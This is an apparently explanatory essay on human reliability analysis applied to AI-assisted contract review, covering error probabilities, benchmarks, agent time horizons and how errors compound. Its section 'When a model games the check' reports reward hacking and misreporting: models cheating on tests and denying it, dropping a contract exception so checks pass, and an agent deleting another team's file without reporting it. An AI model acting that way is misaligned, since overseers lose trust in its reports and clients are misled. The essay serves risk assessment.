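The correction keeps the result below 1. If the lawyer were also new to the work, the multiplier of 10 for low experience would bring the simple product to 4, but the corrected HEP would be 0.80. Writing the missing exception into the summary is an action, and adding its error probability of 0.001 hardly changes either figure.

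### IDHEAS-ECA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its newer method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). Hunter, Pan and their NRC colleagues say the agency is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing reactor events and faulty equipment.

A task can fail through any of five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and interteam coordination. Three factors (how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is) set a base probability for each function the task needs. The other 17 factors supply weights, which the method adds instead of multiplying:

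probability of failure = base × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …].

The full formula also divides by a recovery factor, which is normally 1. The table applies the formula to the lawyer's check, with time pressure as the only weight.

| Function | Base | Weight | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: notice the exception in the schedule | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Understanding: see how it limits the main clause | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 |
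| Decision-making: decide to change the summary | 0.001 | 1.15 | 0.001 |
| Action execution: write the change correctly | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 |

The base of 0.05 is the value for information that no alarm or instruction points to, so that the person has to search for it. The 0.02 is for understanding two related pieces of information together. The other two bases are the lowest the method allows. Interteam coordination doesn't apply to a check by one person. The probability that at least one of the four functions fails is

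*P*c = 1 − 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.999 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.14.

IDHEAS-ECA then adds a term for running out of time, *P*t, the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. The NRC suggests a lognormal distribution for the time a task takes, which allows for a few people who need much longer than the rest, and gives a spread of 0.28 based on work in control rooms. If the lawyer's median time is 40 minutes and she has 60, then

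*P*t = 1 − Φ[ln(60/40) / 0.28] ≈ 0.07,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The complete HEP is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t), or about 0.20.

A control room operator who opens a valve too late has failed, but a lawyer checking a draft can often finish late without failing. So the time term belongs in her HEP only if the deadline would make her approve the draft before she has finished checking it.

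The three methods give error probabilities of 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20. A few other reasonable judgements would change both the differences and the rough agreement, so neither means much. IDHEAS-ECA has the advantage of showing where the probability comes from. About half of it here comes from failures of detection, so software that listed the schedules the draft never cites would probably help more than better instructions for correcting drafts.

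Its numbers also have a clearer origin than SPAR-H's. Each weight is the error rate with a condition present divided by the error rate with it absent, and many weights come from measurements. But the NRC relied most on data from nuclear plants and filled gaps with interpolation and judgement. Where studies showed that a condition hurts performance but gave no usable error rates, the NRC used a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2.

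An analyst modeling a firm where nobody reviews the lawyer's work could justify either of two very different weights. The staffing table assigns a weight of 1.1 to the lack of a peer check or independent reviewer, while the work processes table assigns a weight of 10 for detection to a lack of peer checking or supervision.

### Four places to put the AI

None of the three calculations mentions AI. The lawyer could be checking a draft by a trainee, and the HEPs would be the same.

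Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest four ways existing methods could account for AI. It could count as part of the software's quality, as a source of task complexity, as something the person needs training for, or as a team member, though they thought this last option sounded like science fiction in 2024. The table shows roughly where each option would go for the lawyer's check.

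| The AI counts as | Condition in the contract review | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The lawyer can't see how the model fails | Poor ergonomics, × 10 | System failure modes not transparent, weight of 2 on understanding |
| Complexity | Draft and contract seem to conflict | Moderately complex, × 2 | Conflicting information, base of 0.1 for understanding |
| Training | Nobody has taught her how the model fails | Low experience or training, × 10 | Poor training on the limits of information sources, weight of 14 on detection |
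| Team member | She and the model work badly together | Poor work processes, × 2 | Inadequate team, weight of 2 on every function |

The first and third rows describe nearly the same problem, a lawyer who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes the model makes. Adding the software weight to the earlier IDHEAS-ECA calculation raises her HEP from 0.20 to 0.22. Adding the training weight instead raises the probability of a detection failure to 0.05 × (1 + 1 + 13) = 0.75 and the HEP to 0.78. The methods have no rule for choosing between the two weights, and an analyst who used both would risk counting one problem twice.

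A few existing entries do mention automation, but they fit badly. HEART has a generic task for responding correctly to a system when an automated supervisor accurately interprets its state, with an error probability of 0.00002. Using it here would assume that the draft is accurate, but the analysis needs to cover what happens when it isn't. IDHEAS-ECA has a weight of 9 for an unclear division of work between people and automation. That seems right for a firm where nobody has settled whether the lawyer or the model reads the schedules, but the weight applies only to action execution. It would leave her HEP at 0.20, because her difficulty is in noticing the exception rather than typing it.

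None of these multipliers comes from people working with language models, and none of the three methods has a multiplier for AI based on data. Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* proposes two new factors on its page *SPAR-H*, but gives no multiplier for either: how reliable the AI is for the task, and how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. Skogstad and colleagues would ideally like new task types and factors made for AI, but they don't supply numbers either.

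In principle, a firm could measure one of these weights by giving its lawyers drafts with known omissions, after training only some of them on how the model fails. If the untrained lawyers missed 30 in 100 omissions and the trained ones missed 20, the weight for lack of training would be 1.5. This weight would be fairly specific to that model, that kind of contract and those lawyers.

Reliability is harder to turn into a multiplier because it affects two probabilities that may move in opposite directions: the model's chance of making an error and the person's chance of missing it. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of drafts wrong and the lawyer misses 20 percent of the wrong ones, so 20 clients in 1,000 receive a misleading summary. A better model gets only 2 percent wrong, but the lawyer trusts it more and misses half of the wrong drafts. Only 10 clients in 1,000 are now misled, yet the HEP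 for her check has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. A multiplier below 1 for the better model would have moved that HEP in the wrong direction. The model's lower error rate belongs in the estimate for the AI step.

### Do the methods need rebuilding?

Skogstad and colleagues consider fitting AI into an existing method the easiest of three challenges, but they still see several difficulties. HRA methods use fixed categories for tasks and conditions, so anything outside those categories is hard to include. Nobody fully understands how a system with billions of parameters reaches its outputs, so it may cause unexpected kinds of error. And any analysis of a system that keeps learning will soon be out of date. A law firm can partly avoid this by keeping to one version of a model and repeating the analysis when the version changes.

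They assume that an error probability applies only to the technology and kind of work it came from. That is reasonable, but HRA analysts have never followed it very strictly. As they point out, analysts still use THERP's numbers in industries and with equipment quite unlike a 1983 control room. They take this as a sign that the problem is old. They are right, but it also means that AI must be a bigger change than the earlier ones to justify a new method.

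Bye is more optimistic. He argues that most modern methods start from the human, so analysts can still use them to study a person's role in relation to new technology. IDHEAS-ECA fits this argument well. The NRC calls it "technology neutral", and *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the NRC's report on the method it derives from, uses the term "human-centered".

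Bye's position assumes that an analyst can describe the person's role well enough without knowing much about what is inside the technology. This is mostly true of describing the lawyer's check, because she has to find an exception that nothing points to, whoever wrote the draft. It is less true of estimating her error probability, because how hard she looks depends on what she expects of the author. She may know from experience that trainees forget schedules, but have no idea whether the model does. Bye doesn't work through an example, so it is hard to tell how widely he thinks the existing numbers apply.

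Hildebrandt argues that the methods need changes to their structure, not just new factors. SPAR-H can adjust an HEP for whether an earlier human action failed. With AI, according to the page *SPAR-H*, the probability of an error also depends on whether the AI's recommendation was correct and how the operator responded to it. The page describes this as a fundamental limitation of the method.

The event tree can represent much of the interaction, so the HRA method does not have to represent all of it. In the contract review, the tree can branch on whether the lawyer uploaded every amendment and then on whether the draft is faithful to what she uploaded. The analyst then estimates a separate human error probability (HEP) for her check in each of the four resulting situations. The tree is easy enough to draw, but SPAR-H has no good way to tell the four HEPs apart, and there are no data for doing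 so.

For IDHEAS-ECA, Hildebrandt's changes are smaller. The wiki's page *IDHEAS-ECA* treats the AI as a team member and adds four ways to fail:

- In decision-making, the operator follows a wrong recommendation without judging it independently. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or its silence, in place of looking for oneself.
- In detection, the operator has seen so many useless alerts that a real one goes unnoticed.
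- In understanding, the operator is mistaken about what the AI knows, what mode it is in or how confident it is.
- In teamwork, the operator and the AI disagree, and the operator accepts or dismisses its view without finding out why.

The list is useful, but the last item doesn't fit the published method. IDHEAS-ECA's fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, such as a control room and a crew elsewhere in the plant. The NRC puts communication within a crew under the other four functions. A lawyer and the model on her screen are surely more like one crew than two teams, so her failure to resolve a disagreement with it would count as a failure of understanding or decision-making. The method therefore accommodates AI less readily than the word "teamwork" suggests.

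These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bye is right that an analyst can ask the same questions about the lawyer as about a reactor operator, but the analyst needs data from people who work with AI to answer them with probabilities, as Skogstad and colleagues' argument implies. Hildebrandt's extra branches are worth including in either case.

### Changing roles and fading skills

The second challenge Skogstad and colleagues describe is that AI changes what people do. They expect people in hazardous industries to stay in the decision loop for now, either taking part in every decision or stepping in only for exceptions. HRA suits this kind of supervision fairly well, since operators have long done it.

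But the two arrangements can have very different HEPs. If the lawyer checks every draft, she has some chance of finding the missing exception. If she sees only the contracts that the software flags as unusual, and it doesn't flag this one, her chance of missing the exception is 1. An analyst who used the HEP from the first arrangement would greatly underestimate the chance of error in the second.

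The change can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Skogstad and colleagues argue that as a system improves, people may rely on it more, get bored, lose skill and become slower to step in. Eventually they may be in the loop in name only. A single HEP describes one moment, so it misses this drift. Automation also doesn't always make the work lighter. Skogstad and colleagues cite Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River. He says a last-minute runway change now requires the crew to reset several systems, while a skilled pilot could once have worked it out faster in his head.

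IDHEAS-ECA can roughly estimate how much lost skill might matter. Its weight for going more than four years without refresher training is 5 for detection and 10 for understanding, decision-making and action. Suppose the lawyer has only checked drafts for the past five years and has not read a whole contract unaided. If lack of practice works like lack of training, her HEP rises from 0.20 to 0.50. For a gap of six to twelve months the weight is only 1.2, so an analysis done in the first year after the firm adopts the model would show almost no loss.

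That calculation borrows a weight from a different problem, so it shouldn't count as a measurement. Skogstad and colleagues don't measure the loss of skill either, but draw on their own experience and interviews. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored or reviewed will be able to step in, or even review well, but doesn't answer. For law firms, this is perhaps more worrying than losing skill, because a trainee who starts by checking drafts may never acquire the skill that an experienced lawyer once had.

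The third challenge is indirect effects, such as people expecting more of the AI than it can do, or changes in staffing, workplace culture and the status of a profession. For example, a firm that adopts the model might give each lawyer twice as many contracts. Standard HRA can include the extra time pressure once it exists, but the analyst has to learn about it by talking to the lawyers, because they couldn't find it by examining the software.

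To keep operators alert, Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, in which a language model gives them good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active. This seems unwise in a reactor. A law firm could try a milder version by planting omissions in a few drafts and making sure that someone corrects them before anything reaches a client. The lawyers would practice finding what the model leaves out, and the firm would learn how often they miss it.

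## Estimating the error probability of the AI steps

The event tree formula also requires *e*, the probability that the model's draft is wrong, for which the earlier calculation used an invented value of 0.1. The law firm could instead take a figure from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare models, or test the model on its own contracts. Either method might give an error probability of 0.05. This figure has the same form as an HEP, but its meaning depends on what varies from one trial to the next.

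### Repeated runs and different contracts

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same contract and instruction can produce a correct draft on one run and a wrong one on the next. The error probability can also depend on the contract. A model may be almost perfect on short contracts but often miss an exception in a schedule at the back of a long one.

Two models could both have an error probability of 0.05 over 100 contracts. Model A has a 5 percent chance of error each time it checks a contract, while Model B always fails on the same five contracts. If the firm runs each model three times per contract and takes the majority answer on whether there is an exception, Model A's error probability falls to about 0.007. Model B's stays at 0.05 because it gives the same wrong answer all three times on those five contracts.

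Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the probability that the model errs on a particular contract. Then *e* is the average of *p* over all the contracts the firm receives. If the firm tests *n* randomly chosen contracts *m* times each, the variance of the error rate it measures is

Var(*p*)/*n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nm*),

where E means the average over contracts. Var(*p*)/*n* comes from differences between contracts and the rest from differences between runs. More runs per contract shrink only the part that contains *m*.

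Suppose a tenth of the firm's contracts have an exception in a schedule. The model errs on these with probability 0.41 and on the others with probability 0.01, so its average error probability is 0.05. The table shows the standard error, roughly how far the measured rate will typically be from 0.05.

| Contracts tested | Runs per contract | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.031 |
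| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.010 |

With 50 contracts, the standard error stays at about 0.017 however often the firm repeats the test, so 500 runs on different contracts give a more precise estimate than 5,000 runs on the same 50. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether the model fails on a contract every time or only occasionally, since a second attempt helps only when the failures are occasional.

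The average also understates the risk to a client whose contract has an exception in a schedule. For that client, the probability of a wrong draft is 0.41, eight times the average. The event tree should probably have separate branches for contracts with and without schedules, each with its own *e*. Anyone can see whether a contract has schedules before the model runs.

A system that always gives the same output for the same input still has an error probability. Bye notes that engineers can validate, to a certain extent, that some machine-learning systems behave this way, and can treat them much like ordinary deterministic software. For such a system, *p* is either 0 or 1 for each input, and *e* is the share of inputs on which it fails.

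### A benchmark's tasks and a firm's documents

Because *e* is an average over a set of inputs, it depends on the set chosen. Statisticians call the problem of choosing the set the reference-class problem. A benchmark may contain nothing like the firm's contracts, which may be badly scanned, follow one supplier's odd template or have five amendments.

Changing the tasks can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in results published on 3 September (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). After Artificial Analysis changed the index's tasks, the model's score was 53 on 30 September (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It scored 57 on the next version of the index, announced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An error rate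 would be just as sensitive to the choice of tasks as these composite scores are.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated, so these ratios are rough, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from rounding.

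A benchmark can also overstate the error probability. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its factual test that had become too easy to distinguish between models. This makes sense for ranking models, but a firm with mostly routine contracts could find its own work easier than the test. So nobody has a defensible multiplier for converting a benchmark error rate into one for supply contracts, whereas Swain's early data came with a rough correction for the gap between laboratory and factory.

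A firm can avoid much of the problem by narrowing the model's task and testing it on that task. Bye describes a machine-learning system that controlled the level of a tank in a chemical plant. He argues that engineers can test such a controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs. The law firm could restrict the model to supply contracts, with one instruction, one model version and no access to other files, and draw the test contracts at random from last year's work. It should keep bad scans in the sample, because the model will have to read those too.

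### Current rates and what they count

Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. It calls this the hallucination rate. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both were at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most computation per answer. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

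A hallucination rate of 59 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to 59 percent of all questions. If *a* is the share of all questions it answers correctly and *g* is its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly is (1 − *a*)*g*.

With invented values for *a*, a model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to about 18 percent of all questions. A model that answers only 50 percent correctly but guesses on 4 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to 2 percent and declines to answer the other 48 percent. The second model answers fewer questions correctly but would mislead fewer people. In the contract review, a draft with the note "I could not tell whether Schedule 4 limits this clause" prompts the lawyer to check Schedule 4, while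 a confident guess gives her no reason to check it.

An analyst still can't use either figure as *e*, because the test covers facts a model has to recall, while the drafting model has the contract in front of it and may fail by overlooking something.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, uses a quite different measure. It estimates how often coding agents, models that carry out software tasks by themselves, complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

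The remaining 54 percent of the shorter tasks is not an error probability either, because it would include cases where the agent stopped to ask a sensible question, which a law firm would count as good work. The success rate also depends heavily on the type of task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An HRA table with a single entry for "AI step" would therefore be useless even within one company.

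Error probabilities are even harder to estimate from counts of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports and rates 121 of them as severe. Neither count has a denominator, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. Both collections are more useful earlier in an analysis, when the analyst is listing what could go wrong.

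### How AI errors differ from human ones

Suppose 1,000 contracts contain the same unusual phrase about notice periods, and fifty lawyers review twenty contracts each. If each lawyer has a 2 percent chance of misreading the phrase on each contract, about twenty clients get bad advice. Now suppose one model reviews all 1,000 contracts, with a 2 percent chance of misreading the phrase every time. The expected number of errors is still twenty, but there is a 98 percent chance of no errors and a 2 percent chance of 1,000.

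Engineers call an event like this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables many parts at once. Bye asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody has thought of yet. Whether the 2 percent comes from a lawyer or a model matters a great deal to a firm, its insurer and every other firm that uses the same model, though it makes no difference to a single client.

AI errors can also be harder to notice. A trainee who doesn't understand a clause often writes a vague sentence about it or leaves a note in the margin. But a model's summary can read just as smoothly when it omits an exception, so the lawyer can tell little from the prose about how well the model read the clause.

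The performance shaping factors are different too. Fatigue and stress don't affect a model the way they affect a lawyer, but contract length, scan quality, the wording of the instruction and the effort setting might all affect its performance. The effects of these factors are easier to measure for a model because the firm can run the same contract twice with one word of the instruction changed, whereas a lawyer would remember the contract from the first reading.

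### When a model games the check

HRA's exclusion of sabotage has a mathematical justification. A tired operator turns the wrong valve at roughly the same rate whether or not a colleague will inspect it, but a saboteur looks for a valve that nobody inspects. Past frequency therefore predicts sabotage poorly, and multiplying the chance of the act by the usual chance that inspection misses it greatly underestimates the probability of undetected sabotage.

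Language models sometimes raise the same difficulty through reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. It requires no malice. Suppose the law firm tells the drafting model to keep revising until the quotation check raises no flags. The exception is in a badly scanned schedule, so any quotation from it fails to match the garbled text. The model could report the problem, or it could drop the exception from the summary, after which every remaining quotation would match.

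Tests have found many cases of such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. It used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the records, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

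Cheating can also inflate the success rates an analyst would use to calculate *e*. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. An analyst who used the pass rate would put the error probability at 0.585, but the probability of failing to solve a task without cheating was 0.739.

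The differences between models are very large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines results from the tracker and Faisal's article.

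| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the low figures need care because they are averages. A mean of 0.8 percent could come from a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If the firm's work resembles that scenario, the relevant rate is 20 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about reward hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate in the table. His warning is a commentator's judgement rather than a count, but it is compatible with the low rate if the model cheats in situations that the 25 scenarios don't cover.

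The conditions an AI works under can change its error rate as much as the choice of model. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate in Kouremetis's study from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though they increased cheating in four of the models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, and 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. A law firm that gives the model its past approved summaries as examples might create similar conditions if some of those summaries skipped the difficult schedules.

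HRA can partly handle a model's shortcuts, because it routinely estimates rates under stated conditions. An analyst can list "the model takes a shortcut" as a separate failure event and estimate its probability for a given instruction and check. But it would be a mistake to group shortcuts with ordinary errors and assume that the check catches the same share of both.

For example, suppose 5 percent of drafts contain an ordinary error, and the quotation check misses 30 percent of these. That leaves 1.5 wrong drafts in 100. If another 2 percent contain a shortcut, an error the AI made because it passes the check, all 2 in 100 get through. Shortcuts are less common than ordinary errors in this example, but more of them go undetected. Unless the firm has tested its check against shortcuts, the cautious assumption is that it catches none.

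### How many trials a low rate needs

A firm can measure the rate of a common error by checking a fairly small sample. If the model gets 2 of 50 randomly chosen contracts wrong, the measured rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14 percent. That interval is wide, but both ends are within a factor of ten of the measured rate, which the Reactor Safety Study considered adequate.

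Rare errors are much more expensive to rule out. Suppose the model makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error probability were *e*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty error-free contracts therefore show only that the error probability is probably below 10 percent. Showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If one error occurs, the firm needs about 4,700 trials to show the same limit. Bye contrasts the 94 percent accuracy that might satisfy an AI engineer with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. By the same formula, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take three million error-free trials.

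The 3,000 trials must be 3,000 different contracts, because a hundred runs on each of thirty contracts would provide very little evidence about the error probability on any other contract. The upper limit also applies only to the average contract. If a tenth of the sample has an exception in a schedule, the case the firm worries about most, then the firm has only 300 error-free trials of that case, and the upper limit for it is 0.01.

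Someone also has to check each trial for errors. Checking 3,000 contracts at forty minutes each takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one lawyer's working time. She will miss some errors, and if she finds only 80 percent of them, the firm needs about 3,750 trials with no detected errors to support an upper limit of 0.001 on the error probability.

All this evidence applies to one version of the model. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks apart. A newer version may be better, as with Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. But a better overall score doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular step. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on one test within a separate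 index for coding agents, because it was more likely to omit key facts. In the contract review, omitting a key fact would mislead the client.

The firm can reuse this work across model versions by keeping its test contracts and a list of what a correct summary of each must contain. When the version changes, it runs the new model on the same contracts and checks the drafts against the list, which takes much less time than rereading every contract. It should regularly add recent contracts and set aside some that nobody uses to improve the instruction. Otherwise the instruction will gradually fit the test contracts better than the ones clients send.

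## How errors add up across a chain of steps

The simplest way to combine the steps' error probabilities is to assume that every step must succeed, then multiply the steps' probabilities of success.

### The product rule

Suppose a model extracts twenty clauses from a contract and the client needs all of them to be right. The probability that the first two are right is the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was. If errors are independent, the second probability doesn't depend on the first clause at all. Continuing in the same way to the *n*th clause gives

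P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is a step's probability of success. If every step has the same error probability *e*, this becomes (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

The last column gives the number of steps, *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), at which the overall success rate *p*ⁿ falls to *s*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula: an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times longer.

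### What the rule assumes

The product rule has four premises: every step is necessary, errors are independent, the error rate stays constant, and nobody corrects an error.

The contract review as a whole breaks the premise that every step is necessary. Suppose the lawyer frames the question wrongly 2 percent of the time, the draft is wrong 10 percent of the time, and her check misses 20 percent of wrong drafts. Multiplying the three success rates gives 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71, or a failure rate of 29 percent. But a careless check does no harm when the draft has no error to miss. If her check can't catch a badly framed question, the summary misleads the client when the question is wrong, or when the draft is wrong and she misses it. That probability is

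1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.04.

The product rule fits the twenty clauses inside the drafting step much better than it fits the pipeline of drafting and checking.

Even errors in different clauses are probably not independent. Suppose the model makes no errors in nine contracts out of ten, but has a 10 percent chance of getting each clause wrong in the tenth. Its average error rate is 1 percent per clause, yet it gets all twenty clauses right in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 91 percent, of contracts. The product rule gives only 82 percent. When errors cluster in a few difficult contracts, the product rule underestimates how reliable the work is.

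The assumptions that the error rate stays constant and that no errors are corrected are harder to judge from invented numbers. Most of the research on long AI tasks addresses one or the other.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It summarises each model by its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

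The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it has not failed yet. This chance is the hazard. If it is constant, success falls with task length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The analyst doesn't have to decide how finely to divide the task either, because six ten-minute parts give the same answer as one hour.

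Under the formula, the tasks an agent can handle become much shorter as the required success rate rises. The task length at a success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), where *h* is the half-life. That is about a third of the half-life at 80 percent, 1/69 at 99 percent, and 1/693 at 99.9 percent. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would therefore manage only 52-second tasks at 99 percent reliability.

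For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the constant-hazard formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord thought that was close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while the formula predicts they would be about three times shorter. Ord did not formally test the fit and said that someone should.

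The constant-hazard formula fits people much worse. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord says the formula predicts 6.25 percent at twelve hours, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is about 0.4 percent, and people exceeded it by more than he says.

Ord later gave up the idea. In Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*:

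*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *k* = 1, the hazard is constant, and when *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better still. The three curves are close near 50 percent reliability but differ widely at high reliability.

### The newest task lengths

The horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish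 tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025 the doubling time was seven months.

The individual figures are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update uses a set with longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed.

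The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases, and a constant hazard per minute can't produce that pattern.

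For a law firm, the more important problem is that a 50 percent horizon gives little information about 99 percent reliability. The table shows the results of applying each curve to a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, using a log-logistic slope of 1 and a Weibull *k* of 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
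| Weibull | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

Nobody knows which row best fits current models. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

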